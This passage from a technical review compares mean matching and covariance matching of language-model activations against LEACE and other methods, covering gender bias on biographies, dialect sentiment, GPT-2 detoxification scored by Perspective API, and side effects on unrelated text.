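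They compared the two maps with LEACE and with a post-processing method by Xian, Yin and Zhao, which changes a classifier's predictions but not the activations. Each cell below shows the TPR gap, followed by the accuracy.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 | Llama 2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.155 / 0.799 | 0.168 / 0.676 | 0.143 / 0.786 |
| LEACE | 0.137 / 0.797 | 0.093 / 0.670 | 0.133 / 0.795 |
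| Post-processing | 0.146 / 0.742 | 0.112 / 0.627 | did not converge |
| Mean matching | 0.141 / 0.797 | 0.094 / 0.670 | 0.139 / 0.797 |
| Covariance matching | 0.093 / 0.785 | 0.070 / 0.660 | 0.085 / 0.783 |

Covariance matching leaves the smallest gap for all three models. It removes 40 per cent of the original gap for BERT, 58 per cent for GPT-2 and 41 per cent for Llama 2, while mean matching removes 9, 44 and 3 per cent. Accuracy is 1.0 to 1.4 points lower with covariance matching than with mean matching. A one-point difference in accuracy may not be meaningful, though, because the table has no error bars and Llama 2's accuracy rises by a point when mean matching removes information. The differences in the gap are larger and consistent across the models.

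Post-processing does poorly on both counts, but Xian and colleagues designed it for demographic parity, not for a small TPR gap. Demographic parity requires the classifier to predict each profession equally often for men and women.

LEACE and mean matching give almost the same results. Both make the two groups' means equal, although LEACE moves both groups and deletes a direction, while mean matching moves only the men and deletes nothing. Other linear erasers would probably not help. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that all projections that delete the same directions lead to the same predictions once we retrain a logistic regression without regularisation. So the further reduction on Bios must come from changing something that remains after the means are equal.

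A TPR gap can remain after the means are equalised, for two reasons. First, the map equalises the means of all men and all women, but the TPR gap compares men and women within a profession, and male and female surgeons, for example, can still differ on average. Second, the classifier's scores can be more spread out for one gender than for the other. Suppose the score for "surgeon" averages one unit above the threshold for surgeons of both genders, with a standard deviation of 1 among the women and 1.25 among the men. If the scores are Gaussian, the classifier recognises 84 per cent of the women and 79 per cent of the men. Covariance matching can correct such a difference, but it also works on all men and all women together, so it may not do so within any single profession.

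In this experiment, the classifier is trained on activations that the map has already changed. The result therefore shows how much bias a new classifier learns from them. It is weaker evidence about a language model whose later layers are unchanged.

### Nearest neighbours

Singh and colleagues also checked whether biographies of the same gender still cluster after steering, since their theorem on expected bias by neighbours covers only average distances. They plotted the cosine similarity of every pair of Llama 2 activations for 2,000 men's and 2,000 women's biographies. Before steering, the plot had two blocks, one per gender, which disappeared after steering with either map.

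Counting neighbours shows the difference between mean matching and covariance matching more clearly. For each of 1,000 random biographies, the researchers found the $k$ nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, with $k$ up to 128, and computed the share about people of the same gender. Covariance matching reduced this share more than mean matching did. With covariance matching, the share at $k=128$ was about 52 per cent, which they describe as the chance rate because 52 per cent of the biographies are about men. But two random biographies are about people of the same gender with probability $0.52^2+0.48^2$, or 50.1 per cent, so a slight clustering may remain.

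### Sentiment in two dialects

The second experiment uses Blodgett, Green and O'Connor's 2016 dataset of tweets in African-American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE). The emojis in a tweet determine whether it counts as positive or negative. Singh and colleagues followed a design by Elazar and Goldberg in which half the tweets are positive and half are in AAE, but the share $p$ of AAE tweets that are positive varies from 0.5 to 0.95. At $p=0.95$, 95 per cent of AAE tweets are positive and 95 per cent of SAE tweets are negative, so a classifier can predict most labels from dialect alone. Singh and colleagues took the last hidden state of Llama 2-7b, mapped SAE activations to AAE ones, and predicted sentiment with a logistic regression.

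| $p$ | Gap: no change | Gap: mean | Gap: covariance | Accuracy: no change | Accuracy: mean | Accuracy: covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.064 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.838 |
| 0.55 | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.857 | 0.851 | 0.845 |
| 0.60 | 0.078 | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.865 | 0.853 | 0.847 |
| 0.65 | 0.096 | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.866 | 0.812 | 0.804 |
| 0.70 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.863 | 0.799 | 0.798 |
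| 0.75 | 0.108 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.878 | 0.756 | 0.751 |
| 0.80 | 0.134 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 0.881 | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| 0.85 | 0.146 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.888 | 0.710 | 0.709 |
| 0.90 | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.687 |
| 0.95 | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 0.907 | 0.647 | 0.647 |

Both maps reduce the gap in every setting. Mean matching leaves the smaller gap in seven of the ten settings, with an average of 0.034 against 0.042 for covariance matching, and its accuracy is never lower. The differences are small enough to be noise, but overall the results don't favour covariance matching. Singh and colleagues conclude that steering completely removes the link between skewed data and a biased classifier. That fits the settings up to 0.90, but both maps leave their largest gap at 0.95.

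They also describe the effect on accuracy as moderate, though the loss at $p=0.95$ is large in both the main text and the appendix. In the appendix, the source of the table above, accuracy falls from 90.7 to 64.7 per cent, and guessing would score 50. The main text gives 63.5 per cent instead of 64.7. The two also disagree at $p=0.5$, where the main text gives a drop from 75.9 to 75.1 per cent but the appendix starts from 84.5.

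### Where the accuracy goes

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable because the unsteered classifier uses the real correlation between dialect and sentiment in the data. Its accuracy rises with $p$, so the test tweets must be skewed too. A classifier that ignored dialect but detected sentiment as well as before should score about 0.845 at any $p$, as the original does on the balanced data. By this estimate, no longer using dialect accounts for about 6 of the 26 points lost at $p=0.95$, and damage to the sentiment information accounts for the other 20.

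The shift causes this damage because the difference in means contains sentiment as well as dialect. Suppose that sentiment moves an activation to +1 or −1 along one axis, and that dialect acts along another. At $p=0.95$ the AAE mean is 0.9 on the sentiment axis and the SAE mean is −0.9, so mean matching adds 1.8 to every SAE tweet. The negative SAE tweets move from −1 to 0.8, close to the positive AAE tweets at 1. These two groups have opposite sentiments and make up 95 per cent of the data.

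More generally, in this simple model mean matching multiplies the difference between the average positive and the average negative activation by $4p(1-p)$. This factor is 1 for balanced data, 0.84 at $p=0.7$ and 0.19 at $p=0.95$. Covariance matching cannot undo this reduction because it moves the means in the same way.

Holsteg and colleagues observed the same problem with erasure. They varied how strongly gender predicted whether a Bios biography in the training data belonged to a professor. They then tested on data in which the two were unrelated, where losing gender as a shortcut does not lower accuracy. As the training correlation grew, LEACE and a second eraser fell further behind Holsteg and colleagues' own method, SPLICE, which makes the class means equal but preserves the covariance between the activations and the profession label. They did not test covariance matching.

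One could also compute the difference between the dialects separately for positive and negative tweets, and shift by the average of the two differences. In the simple model, this removes the dialect and leaves sentiment unchanged. But the activations would no longer be linearly guarded, because sentiment would still predict dialect. Guarding them on data this skewed requires removing much of the sentiment information.

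Ravfogel and colleagues prove a related result for guardedness defined by accuracy. If the two groups are equally large and no linear classifier can identify the group better than chance, then a linear classifier with two labels must label the same share of each group positive. In these tweets, a share $p$ of one dialect and $1-p$ of the other are positive, so such a classifier's accuracy is at most $1.5-p$, which is 0.55 at $p=0.95$.

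The measured accuracy of 0.647 is above that ceiling, which suggests that the steered activations still reveal the dialect to some extent. The results at $p=0.85$ suggest the same. After mean matching, the gap is only 0.009 and the accuracy is 0.710. If the classifier is equally good at both sentiments, it must correctly label about 71 per cent of tweets of each sentiment in both dialects. It therefore labels about 65 per cent of AAE tweets and 35 per cent of SAE tweets positive, so someone who saw only its labels could guess the dialect correctly 65 per cent of the time.

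Equal means don't strictly rule this out, since they guarantee guardedness only for convex losses, but errors in the gate seem a likelier cause. The gate has to predict the dialect, which appears to be hard to read from these activations. At $p=0.95$, predicting from the dialect alone would give an accuracy of 0.95, but the unsteered classifier reached only 0.907. Singh and colleagues report the gate's accuracy for gender but not for dialect.

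### Why the covariance helps on one task and not the other

The choice of model doesn't explain why covariance matching helped more on the biographies than in the dialect experiment, because Llama 2-7b appears in both. On the biographies, its gap was 0.139 with mean matching and 0.085 with covariance matching. The skew in the dialect data can't fully explain the difference either. At $p=0.5$, where dialect and sentiment are unrelated, the two maps still leave practically the same gap, and covariance matching is slightly less accurate.

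The number of labels is a more promising explanation. Ravfogel and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a classifier can leak a linearly guarded attribute through its predictions only if it has more than two labels. They removed gender from BERT's activations for Bios with a linear eraser, then trained classifiers to leak as much of it as possible. With four to eight labels, the classifiers' predictions revealed gender almost perfectly. Sentiment has two labels and profession has 28, so mean matching might be enough for the tweets but not for the biographies.

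Ravfogel and colleagues, however, trained those classifiers specifically to leak gender, whereas ordinary profession classifiers are not trained to do so. Leakage also differs from a TPR gap, because a classifier that recognises male and female surgeons equally well still leaks gender if more of the surgeons are men. And the number of labels doesn't explain why mean matching removed 44 per cent of the gap for GPT-2 but only 3 per cent for Llama 2, on the same 28 professions. Running both maps on pairs of professions would be a direct test, but nobody seems to have done it.

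Another possibility is that the two dialects have nearly equal covariances, which would make the two maps almost the same. The design of the experiment makes this plausible. Mixing positive and negative tweets adds variance along the line between the two sentiment means, in proportion to $p(1-p)$. The share of positive tweets is $p$ in AAE and $1-p$ in SAE, so the mixture adds the same amount to both covariances if the difference between the sentiment means is the same in both dialects. In Bios, by contrast, men and women are spread over 28 professions in different proportions, which alone will generally make their covariances differ.

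If that is right, covariance matching on Bios copies, among other things, the women's mix of professions, which could explain why accuracy falls by about a point. The benefit would also depend on how a dataset was put together. The Bures distances used in the previous section's test would show how much the covariances differ on each task, but Singh and colleagues don't report any.

Estimation error may also have contributed. Singh and colleagues reduced the biography activations to 768 dimensions but don't mention doing so for the tweets, so the tweet covariance may have been much harder to estimate. An inaccurate matrix could cancel a small real benefit. There was also less room for improvement on the tweets, because mean matching had already reduced the average gap to 0.034, compared with 0.139 on Bios for the same model.

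Of these explanations, similar covariances and too little data best fit the results in the balanced setting, where the gap was the same and accuracy was slightly lower or no better. The number of labels may contribute, but it would explain only why mean matching suffices, not why the larger map would reduce accuracy.

### Turning mapped activations back into text

Avitan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original paper, converted mapped activations back into text to see what the map changes in the representation of a person, which we can't learn from a TPR gap. They used an inversion method by Morris and colleagues, in which one model proposes a text for a given activation. A second model then compares that text's activation with the given one and repeatedly revises the text to bring the two closer.

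Even without steering, the inversion paraphrases the text and changes numbers and places. The reconstructed texts are also more predictable than the originals, with a perplexity of 18.2 under Mistral 7B, compared with 22.6 for the originals. Covariance matching hardly changes the perplexity of the reconstructions (18.3), so the steered activations still correspond to fluent text.

Five native English speakers judged samples of 100 biographies per condition. After the map from women to men, they read 82 per cent of the women's biographies as about a man, up from 3 per cent. In the other direction, they read 86 per cent of the men's biographies as about a woman, up from 10 per cent. For MiMiC+, which adds twice the difference in means on top of the full map, the figures were 84 and 88 per cent.

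LEACE, which is supposed to erase gender, did not produce neutral texts. After erasure, the annotators read 66 per cent of the women's biographies as male and labelled only 8 per cent unclear. The inversion model has to write some pronoun, and it apparently tends to write "he" when the activations lie between the two groups.

Readability suffered more when the map changed biographies of women into biographies of men. Annotators found the original more readable in 71 cases and the rewrite in 21, while from men to women the counts were 41 and 44. Inversion error affects both directions, so it doesn't by itself explain the difference. Avitan and colleagues report no significant loss of grammatical quality, but their test counts every tie against the original. From women to men, 57 pairs were tied on grammar, and annotators preferred the original in 37 of the other 43.

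The map also changed much more than pronouns and names. Avitan and colleagues compared word frequencies in the steered texts with those in texts inverted without steering. Steering from men to women made "domestic", "maternal" and "happy" more common and "enterprise", "hardware" and "prof" rarer. Steering from women to men made "developer" and "managers" more common and "classrooms" and "caring" rarer. In biographies of male doctors, the map often replaced "Dr." with "Ms".

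Individual examples show how this can alter the facts. A male paediatrician's biography mentions certification by a board of paediatrics, which becomes certification by an academy of nurse practitioners in the version about a woman. Another biography describes a Florida lawyer who handled a variety of issues. One rewrite adds family law to the practice, and the MiMiC+ rewrite makes the whole practice family law, including child custody.

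We should expect these changes from matching class statistics, because the map makes the average man's biography resemble the average woman's in everything that differs between them in the dataset, including their jobs. So it does not show what the activation would have been if *only* the person's gender had been different, which is the question that motivated the method. The study did not test mean matching alone, so it can't show whether also matching the covariance makes these side effects better or worse.

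### Training on the rewritten biographies

Avitan and colleagues then used the rewrites as extra training data. A classifier trained on male and female versions of each biography, both with the same profession label, should learn to rely less on gender. They trained profession classifiers on RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, using 14,560 biographies of at most 64 tokens, and averaged the results over three runs. The TPR gap here is in percentage points.

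| Training data | Accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.42 | 14.27 |
| Reconstructions without steering | 81.52 | 13.69 |
| Biographies with gender words removed | 85.33 | 11.22 |
| Originals plus LEACE rewrites | 86.59 | 12.95 |
| Originals plus covariance-matching rewrites | 86.12 | 12.13 |
| Originals plus MiMiC+ rewrites | 85.76 | 10.59 |

Adding the covariance-matching rewrites reduces the gap by 15 per cent and lowers accuracy only slightly. Deleting pronouns and other gender words reduces the gap by 21 per cent but lowers accuracy by about a point. Only MiMiC+ reduces the gap more than deletion does. Its advantage over the ordinary map comes entirely from moving the mean further, since both give the activations the same covariance.

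The comparison lacks a control that adds unsteered reconstructions to the originals, which would show how much of the effect comes from having more text. The size of the random variation is also unclear, because Avitan and colleagues give spreads of up to 0.02 for the gaps without stating the unit. If the spreads are fractions, they reach two percentage points, and the difference between LEACE and covariance matching is well within the random variation.

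An alternative is to edit the text directly, which gives more control over what changes. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) describes edits that turn Bios biographies of attorneys and paralegals into male, female or neutral versions, which makes it possible to set the correlation between gender and occupation at will. For paralegals, the test set includes only biographies that the editor could turn into all three versions.

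### Later work

No one seems to have published a replication of the TPR-gap results in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have used the map for other purposes, such as fact editing by Scialanga and colleagues, but those studies don't test whether it reduces bias in classification.

The closest independent evidence comes from Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*. They fitted the map from men's to women's biographies in GPT-2 XL and had the model continue 250 biographies from their first eight tokens, with and without steering. To make the two versions comparable, they inferred the random choices behind the original continuation and reused them in the steered one. The most probable profession changed along with the gender in 40 per cent of cases, but in only 4 per cent when they constrained the steered text to preserve the profession.

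This agrees with the shifts in vocabulary that Avitan and colleagues found, and it comes from a group that shares no authors with the original paper. But eight tokens often don't determine the profession, so even a small disturbance could make the model produce a different one. Pona and colleagues did not run mean matching for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 40 per cent is due to the covariance.

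## Evidence on toxicity and on unrelated text

Detoxification tests the two maps more strictly than the bias experiments do, because the rest of the model is unchanged and has to produce sensible text from the steered activations. In 2024, Singh and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019. The model was already old and small, so the exact figures may not carry over to current models. The comparison between the maps is still useful, because Singh and colleagues tested each one with and without a gate and also measured the damage to ordinary text.

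### The GPT-2 experiment

Singh and colleagues fitted both maps to activations from the ends of labelled comments, half of them toxic and half not, and applied the maps to the last hidden state with the nearer-mean gate. The prompts were 10,000 non-toxic sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. GPT-2 sometimes continues even a harmless opening with insults or swearing. The model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each opening, sampling each token from only the most likely ones that together had 90 per cent of the probability.

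Perspective API, an online classifier run by the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, gave every continuation a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among an opening's 25 continuations, averaged over the openings. The toxicity probability is almost certainly the share of openings with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5, as Gehman and colleagues defined it. Singh and colleagues describe it as the share of all continuations, but if a quarter of all continuations were toxic, most openings would probably have a toxic one among their 25, and the expected maximum would be well above the reported 0.39. To check fluency, Singh and colleagues measured the perplexity of the continuations under GPT-2 XL, which is about twice as large as the model that generated them.

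| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 |
| Mean matching | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 |
| Covariance matching | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 |
| DAPT | 0.27 | 0.09 | 30.27 |
| Goodtriever | 0.22 | 0.04 | 27.11 |
| DExperts | 0.21 | 0.02 | 27.15 |

Covariance matching lowers the expected maximum toxicity by 26 per cent and the toxicity probability by 64 per cent, while mean matching lowers them by 15 and 36 per cent. With 10,000 prompts, the sampling error of a toxicity probability is below half a percentage point, so the choice of prompts can't explain the difference between the maps. Refitting the maps on other comments might change the results by more than that, but Singh and colleagues don't report this variation.

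Both measures depend on the worst of 25 continuations, so they make toxic text look more common than it is. If every opening carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 0.25 would correspond to one toxic continuation in 87. Mean matching would reduce that to one in 144 and covariance matching to one in 266. The true rates must be higher, because some openings are riskier than others, but toxic continuations are probably still a small minority.

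The steered text is also less fluent, with perplexity rising by 14 per cent under mean matching and 24 per cent under covariance matching. Covariance matching also makes the wording more repetitive, lowering the ratio of distinct tokens to all tokens from 0.58 to 0.54, while mean matching leaves it unchanged. Singh and colleagues print six pairs of continuations. None of the steered versions contains swearing, and some read well. In one pair, an American football player shouts an obscenity at his former coach in the unsteered version and thanks him in the steered one, but another steered version ends by repeating the word "science" three times.

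### What the better methods need

Singh and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from an earlier paper by Pozzobon and colleagues. DAPT trains the whole model further on non-toxic text, and generation then takes no more compute than before. Covariance matching comes close to DAPT on all three measures without any training, which is the best argument for the map in this experiment.

DExperts does much better. It fine-tunes two extra language models, one on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments. At every step, it adds the difference between their next-token scores to the original model's scores. In the version shown here, both extra models are the size of GPT-2 large, so generation takes about three times as much computation. The covariance-matching map multiplies a vector of 1,280 numbers by a matrix, which adds about 0.2 per cent to the original model's computation.

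Goodtriever, Pozzobon and colleagues' own method, needs neither fine-tuning nor gradients during generation, although Singh and colleagues write that all the competing methods need one or the other. It looks up similar contexts in stored collections of toxic and non-toxic text and uses them to adjust the next-token probabilities. This requires storage and a search at every token, but no training. Goodtriever leaves much less toxicity than covariance matching, at a lower perplexity.

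Some of the methods that need more compute do worse than the map on at least one measure. PPLM, which computes gradients while it generates, only reduces the expected maximum toxicity to 0.38. GeDi reduces it to 0.24, but the perplexity of its output is 48.12.

### Steering without the gate

In an appendix, Singh and colleagues apply both maps to every activation, regardless of which class it seems to belong to. They also measure the steered model's own perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with hardly any toxic text. Ideally, detoxification would not change this perplexity.

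| Map | Applied to | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of the output | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 | 22.6 |
| Mean matching | Toxic side only | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 | 22.72 |
| Covariance matching | Toxic side only | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean matching | Everything | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.65 |
| Covariance matching | Everything | 0.17 | 0.03 | 36.44 | 54.0 |

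Covariance matching without a gate has the lowest expected maximum toxicity of the methods that Singh and colleagues list, although DExperts has a lower toxicity probability. But ungated covariance matching also raises perplexity on WikiText-2 from 22.6 to 54.0, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the actual next word falls by more than half. Singh and colleagues left this run out of their main comparison because of the increase in perplexity. Some of the fall in toxicity may come from this damage, since a model that predicts English badly will also reproduce the abusive parts of its training data less faithfully.

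The two perplexities can move so differently because they measure different things. For the output, GPT-2 XL scores text that the steered model generated, and this perplexity can be low if the steered model keeps to safe, predictable phrases. On WikiText-2, the steered model predicts text that people wrote, including names, dates and turns of phrase that it would never have generated.

The WikiText-2 column also allows a cleaner comparison of the two maps than the toxicity scores do. The text is fixed, and an edit to the last hidden state affects only the prediction at that position, so the nearer-mean gate selects exactly the same tokens for both maps. On those tokens, mean matching raises the log perplexity by about 0.005 and covariance matching by about 0.068. Even allowing for rounding, the increase from covariance matching is at least nine times as large.

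Without the gate, steering also changes the tokens that the gate would have left unchanged, which adds about 0.04 to the damage for mean matching and about 0.80 for covariance matching. We would expect a large effect from a matrix fitted to correct the covariance of the toxic class, since it distorts the covariance of ordinary text.

### Comparing the maps at equal side effects

With the same gating, covariance matching always leaves less toxicity and has larger side effects than mean matching. To decide whether the matrix is worth using, we need to compare the maps when their side effects are about equal. The table contains one such pair, mean matching without the gate and covariance matching with it.

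The two runs have similar results. Mean matching has slightly lower expected maximum toxicity (0.28 against 0.29), lower perplexity on WikiText-2 (23.65 against 24.2) and more varied wording (0.59 distinct tokens per token against 0.54). Covariance matching has a lower toxicity probability (0.09 against 0.11) and lower output perplexity (30.7 against 32.4). Mean matching without the gate therefore gives most of the benefit of gated covariance matching, if a rise of about 5 per cent in the perplexity of ordinary text is acceptable.

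In all four steered runs, the perplexity of the output rises by between 0.54 and 0.70 for each 0.01 fall in expected maximum toxicity. By this measure, covariance matching mostly moves the model further along the same trade-off between toxicity and fluency as mean matching. The two stronger methods, DExperts and Goodtriever, have a much better trade-off, with perplexity rising by about 0.14 for the same fall in toxicity.

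This comparison is inconclusive because switching off a gate is a crude way to strengthen a shift. A better experiment would multiply the gated shift by increasing factors and plot toxicity against perplexity, then do the same for covariance matching at partial strength. Singh and colleagues tested the gated shift only at full strength, where it raises perplexity on WikiText-2 by 0.12, compared with 1.6 for gated covariance matching. It could therefore be strengthened considerably before it raised perplexity as much.

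### A shift of the last hidden state reweights the vocabulary

The success of the ungated shift is surprising when we consider how simple it is at this position in the model. Each token $v$ gets the score $e_v^\top h$, where $e_v$ is its row of the output matrix $E$, so adding $\delta$ to every last hidden state raises the score by $e_v^\top\delta$, whatever the text. The new probabilities are

$$p'(v)\;\propto\;p(v)\,\exp(e_v^\top\delta).$$

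Ungated mean matching therefore multiplies each token's probability by a factor fixed for that token, then rescales the results to add up to 1. It works like a list of discouraged and encouraged words. If the factor is 1/20 for some swear word and 1 for everything else, a word that had a probability of 2 per cent now has 0.1 per cent, and the restriction to the top 90 per cent will usually remove it. If the context made the swear word 90 per cent likely, it still has a probability of 31 per cent.

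The gate restricts the use of the list to contexts on the toxic side. Covariance matching also adds a term that varies with the context:

$$p'(v)\;\propto\;p(v)\,\exp\!\big(e_v^\top\delta+e_v^\top(W-I)(h-\mu_s)\big).$$

The ungated shift does about as well as gated covariance matching, even though it can't take context into account. So this second term, which could in principle discourage a word only where it would be an insult, doesn't seem to bring much benefit of that kind. This may be partly due to the toxicity measure. If most of the high-scoring continuations contain swear words, making those words rarer is enough to lower the score. More subtle abuse would be a better test of the matrix.

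This argument applies only to the last hidden state. At an earlier layer, the effect of a constant shift also depends on the context, because the layers that follow are non-linear.

### Sentence endings and the middle of sentences

Singh and colleagues suggest that an affine map may be too simple to equal the best methods. Another possible reason for the gap is that the maps are fitted to the ends of comments but applied in mid-sentence. This matters because the model predicts the next token from the last hidden state at the current one. At the end of a comment, that state reflects what might follow a finished remark, while in mid-sentence the model may need it to predict a noun or a verb.

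It should do more harm to covariance matching than to mean matching. Suppose that activations in mid-sentence have an average of $\mu_s+m$, where $m$ is an offset that has nothing to do with toxicity. Mean matching moves this average by $\delta$, as intended. The full map moves it by

$$\delta+(W-I)\,m,$$

so it turns a harmless difference of position into an additional push in some arbitrary direction. In the two-dimensional example from the derivation, an offset of $(0,2)$ adds a push of about $(0.49,0.66)$ to the intended $(3,0)$. Texts from a different source, such as Wikipedia articles instead of comments, may have an offset of their own, and that could account for part of the damage on WikiText-2.

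The offset can also cause the gate to misclassify activations. If it points towards the non-toxic mean, the gate will miss toxic activations in mid-sentence, and if it points the other way, harmless ones will trigger the gate.

Sampling error also affects the matrix more than the mean shift. The training set has about 15,000 comments labelled toxic, or 12 for each of the 1,280 dimensions. By a rough formula for spherical Gaussian classes, an unregularised matrix fitted to 15,000 texts per class misplaces an activation by about a fifth of its typical distance from the class mean, while the mean shift misplaces it by about 1 per cent of that distance.

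With a better fit, preferably to text that the model itself wrote, covariance matching might therefore do better than it did here.

### Scoring by a single classifier

The toxicity results all depend on Perspective's scores. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the classifier, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models, and concluded that it was never fit for such a central role.

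Singh and colleagues treat the score as the probability that a person would find the text toxic. One objection from Hartmann and colleagues is that it doesn't correspond to how common or severe toxicity is, or to how far human annotators agree. Jigsaw scaled it on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, very unlike the continuations of harmless openings. The threshold of 0.5 is therefore a convention, which matters more for judging how much toxicity remains than for comparing two maps.

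The classifier also makes systematic errors. In Jigsaw's early tests, it gave high scores to harmless sentences that named an identity, such as "I am a gay man". Later studies found that it penalises reclaimed slurs and misses hateful text that contains no hateful words. A steered model could therefore lower its score by avoiding any mention of gay people, which would appear in the results as detoxification. It could also keep producing veiled insults without affecting its score.

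Such errors are especially dangerous here because Jigsaw also released the comments to which Singh and colleagues fitted their maps. Hartmann and colleagues point out that datasets labelled for toxicity usually derive from the annotation scheme behind Perspective's training data. If the annotators tended to mark comments that mention certain groups as toxic, the maps will steer the model away from mentioning those groups, and the classifier will rate the resulting text as less toxic. Covariance matching copies more of the dataset's statistics than mean matching does, so the shared errors might improve its toxicity scores more, though nobody has tested this.

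Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without providing version numbers or a list of changes. Pozzobon and colleagues scored RealToxicityPrompts again with a later version and found that about 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49 per cent. Singh and colleagues copied the results of competing methods from a paper published a year earlier, so small differences between those methods and their own maps may reflect a change in the classifier. The comparison between their two maps should not be affected, provided they scored both at about the same time.

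Replication with the original instrument will be impossible after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another tool. A group that already has access could still rerun the ablation as late as early December 2026, since its five rows require 1.25 million scores, or about two weeks at one request per second.

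Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 datasets. These scores don't cover new continuations, but researchers could train a substitute on them and check how closely it agrees with Perspective. Scoring both maps with several unrelated classifiers and a sample of human judgements would work just as well for comparing mean and covariance matching.

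### Side effects with the sampling noise held fixed

Perplexity on WikiText-2 measures how well a steered model predicts existing text, but not how steering changes what the model writes about unrelated subjects. A language model picks its words at random, so two samples would differ even without steering. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, 2024) solved this problem by giving the original and steered models the same random choices. Ravfogel and co-author Cotterell had helped develop covariance matching, so they were testing their own method.

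Their approach relies on a standard way of sampling. Let $\ell_v$ be the model's score for token $v$. If we add independent random noise $u_v$ from a Gumbel distribution to every score and pick the token with the highest total,

$$w=\arg\max_v\,(\ell_v+u_v),$$

then each token comes up with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it. All the randomness is now in the noise. We can keep the noise, change the scores by steering, and see which token wins.

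Suppose two candidate words have scores of 2.0 and 1.5 and noise of 0.1 and 0.3, so the first wins by 2.1 to 1.8. The first still wins if steering raises the second word's score by 0.2, but the second wins if steering raises it by 0.4. Without steering, the model would write the same text again, so every difference between the two versions is due to the intervention, either directly or because an earlier word changed.

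The noise behind existing text is unknown, but Ravfogel and colleagues show how to draw noise consistent with the text. At each position they first draw the winning total, which follows a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log\sum_v e^{\ell_v}$. They then draw the total of every other token from its own Gumbel distribution, cut off at the winning total. Subtracting the scores from these totals gives the noise.

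For the main test, they took the first five words of random sentences from English Wikipedia and had a model continue them by up to 25 tokens. They collected 500 continuations for each intervention and generated a steered counterpart to each. One intervention was covariance matching from men's to women's biographies, at layer 16 of GPT-2 XL and of Llama 3-8b. Another was MEMIT, which edits a single fact by changing some of the model's weights. They used it to make GPT-2 XL place the Louvre in Rome and the koalas' habitat in New Zealand. None of these interventions should have much effect on random Wikipedia sentences.

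They measured the effect by the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, relative to length. For MEMIT it was 10 to 15 per cent, the lowest of all the interventions. They give the distances for the gender map only as a plot, but they also print the results for five randomly chosen openings, the same five for each intervention:

| Intervention | Model | Continuations that changed |
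|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, Louvre | GPT-2 XL | 1 of 5 |
| MEMIT, koalas | GPT-2 XL | 1 of 5 |
| Covariance matching, gender | GPT-2 XL | 5 of 5 |
| Covariance matching, gender | Llama 3-8b | 5 of 5 |

In GPT-2 XL, the original and steered texts match for 1 to 12 words after the opening, then diverge. For example, a sentence about a teachers' event becomes one about a teachers' group. Ravfogel and colleagues explain that a small change in one word alters the context for all later words, so the differences accumulate. A large edit distance can therefore result from a small effect on each prediction, and the new text isn't necessarily worse.

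They also steered the openings of professors' biographies, where the gender map is supposed to have an effect. Over the whole sample, "her", "she", "clinical" and "psychology" were among the words that increased most, while "novel" and "complex" became rarer. In the five random examples from GPT-2 XL, however, the side effects are easier to find than the intended effect. Steering changes one man's department from education to microbiology. Four of the five steered versions use "he" or "his" and none uses "she", although one of the originals did.

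Several choices in this experiment probably made the side effects larger. Ravfogel and colleagues describe steering every token and mention no gate, the setting that did so much damage to ordinary text in the toxicity experiment. They fitted the map to activations averaged over all the tokens of a biography but applied it to the activations of single tokens, which vary much more. The matrix therefore had to act on much larger deviations than those used to fit it. They also fitted the map only to biographies of professors. The comparison with MEMIT is also uneven, because changing one fact about the Louvre should affect far less text than changing gender.

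More importantly for judging what the covariance adds, the experiments did not include mean matching with the same biographies and layer. The only constant shift tested was in a version of Llama 3 steered towards truthfulness, and it also changed all five continuations. But the released model used for that test has "instruct" in its name, so instruction tuning may explain part of the change. Rerunning the gender test with $W=I$ would need no new data and would show how many of the side effects come from the matrix.

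## Choosing between a shift, a full covariance map and other maps

The full covariance map has acquired several competitors since 2024, and most of them need far less labelled data. Linear-AcT, from researchers at Apple, rescales each coordinate separately. MidSteer moves every activation along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on a linear score. CHaRS divides the activations into clusters and gives each cluster its own shift. At $D=4{,}096$, the maps require estimates of the following size:

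| Map | What it matches | Numbers to estimate from labelled texts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | Means | 8,192 |
| Linear-AcT | Means and, approximately, the spread of each coordinate | 16,384 |
| CHaRS with 4 clusters | Cluster centres | 32,768 |
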